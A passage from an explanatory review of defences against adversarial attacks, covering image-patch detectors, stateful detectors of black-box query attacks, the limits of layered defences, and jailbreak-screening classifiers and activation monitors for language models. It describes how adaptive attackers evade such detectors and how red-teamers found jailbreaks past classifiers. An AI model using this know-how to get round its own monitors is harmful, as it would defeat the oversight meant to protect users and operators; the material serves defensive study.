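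PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. In a test with printed patches and 540 photographs, many of the other defences outperformed it because it tended to mistake people for patches and blank them out, so its false alarms hid people just as the attack was meant to.

Jedi and Zmask resist adaptive attacks for a better reason. Jedi looks for areas with unusually complex detail, and Zmask looks for areas that activate the network unusually strongly. Zheng and colleagues found that changing a patch to avoid these features also makes it worse at hiding people. This is roughly what the intrinsic-difference assumption requires, though only for patches, and neither defence is very effective to begin with.

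Defences that learn from examples of patches have the same weakness as detectors trained on known attacks. Against one kind of patch, SAC scored 4. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which did not include that kind, it scored 71. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22.

Two of the 11 defences have mathematical guarantees, but only if the defender can assume limits on the number and size of the patches. With a single patch and one common model, they scored about 69, compared with 87 for PAD and 62 for SAC. The scores for PAD and SAC come from ordinary attacks, so a better attack could lower them.

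### Sequences of similar queries

An attacker who can't inspect a model may have to find an adversarial example by sending it thousands of slightly different images and checking its outputs. The sequence looks suspicious even if no single image does. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector for such sequences.

Chen and colleagues' system stores each user's recent images as lists of 256 numbers. The lists come from a network trained to give similar numbers to images that look alike. For each new image, the system computes the average distance to the 50 most similar stored ones. If that average is below a threshold, it closes the account. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them in random order.

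Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times, while the other needed 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, the earliest the system can react, because it needs 50 stored images for comparison. An attacker would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of detections by disguising the queries, but could not defeat the system completely.

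The system can't detect an attacker who works offline on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. The false positive rate of 0.1% was measured on unrelated photographs, but many honest users send photographs that resemble each other, such as frames from a security camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured false alarms in Blacklight, a later system that compares queries across all accounts. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged 31% of harmless queries in their CIFAR-10 test and 42% in their ImageNet test, mostly because of camera images. They could tune it to flag no harmless queries, but then it caught only 67% of attack queries in the CIFAR-10 test and 54% in the ImageNet test.

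Their own system adds a second check. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the classifier's probabilities tend to drift in one direction. In a series of similar but harmless images, the probabilities should vary without a pattern. The system flags a series only if the images are similar and a statistical test finds a pattern in the probabilities. Its average detection rate for attack queries was 100%, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.

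Lee, Fang and Chang shuffled the camera images in that test, which would remove any natural drift, such as fading daylight. A separate test with successive images produced no false alarms, though it covered only 100 sequences of 50 images. A false-alarm rate of 6% would still be far too high for a service that closes accounts automatically.

Any such system has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures.

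### What a second layer adds

People often defend an imperfect detector as one layer among several. The argument is sound if the layers make independent errors. If two such tests each miss 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both.

Two tests may appear to make independent errors on a fixed set of attacks made without regard to them, but an adaptive attacker can make those errors coincide. Suppose an attacker can produce 10,000 altered versions of an image that all fool the classifier. If each test independently misses 5% of them, each misses 500, and about 25 get past both. An oblivious attacker who picks a version at random has a 0.25% chance of choosing one of those 25, but an adaptive attacker searches for one and sends it, so both tests fail every time.

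A second layer of defence may still make adversarial examples harder to find or force the attacker to distort the image more. How much it helps depends on what the layers measure. A second test computed from the same image often adds little, because an attacker can follow the gradients of both tests at once.

Layers work better together when avoiding one makes another more effective. For example, an attacker who wants to avoid the query monitor of Chen and colleagues has to work offline and rely on transferred examples, which succeed less often. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the monitor with a form of adversarial training designed to resist transferred examples. The combination can make an attack much harder even if each layer can be broken.

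### Classifiers that screen language models

Deployed systems that interpret images were still easy to fool in 2026. Zhang and colleagues do not expect a robust model soon and suggest changes to the surrounding system instead. A model could explain its reasoning, so that users notice when it interprets an image differently than they do, and cameras could attach cryptographic proof of where an image came from.

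Companies that run language models use classifiers to screen traffic for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output it would normally refuse. Attackers can rewrite prompts freely, with no perturbation budget, but false alarms cause the same problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early system flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions and 26% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the smaller ones interpreted the questions poorly.

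*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, two-stage version from Anthropic. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's own activations, so it needs almost no extra computation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, and the system decides using both scores. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it.

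In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of queries to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 per million. If 100 in a million queries were attacks and the system caught 90, about 18% of its refusals would be correct, compared with under 1% in the first example of this section.

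The table compares this system with earlier ones. A serious weakness is that one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

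The fall in cost is the clearest gain. The last figure for weaknesses is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The previous generation's rate would give 3.7 discoveries on average, but still about a 12% chance of one or none. People hired to attack the system spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside that programme did find such methods for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

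Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the layers' errors overlap. On a set of recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Attackers could not adapt the recorded attempts to the combination, so the tests with human attackers are better evidence that it is robust.

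Evading these classifiers can also make the language model less useful to the attacker, much as evading an image detector can require more distortion. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that had worked on the previous generation of classifiers. One reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other reduced it to 49%. The difference is a concern because someone may find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

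Newer monitors follow AI agents through long tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's activations at every word or part of a word. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless records, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. A 5% false alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking. The harmless records were deliberately difficult, however, so everyday use should cause fewer false alarms.

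They also replayed attacks that people had adapted to the language model and estimated that the monitor would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. In a replay, the attackers have no chance to respond to the monitor.
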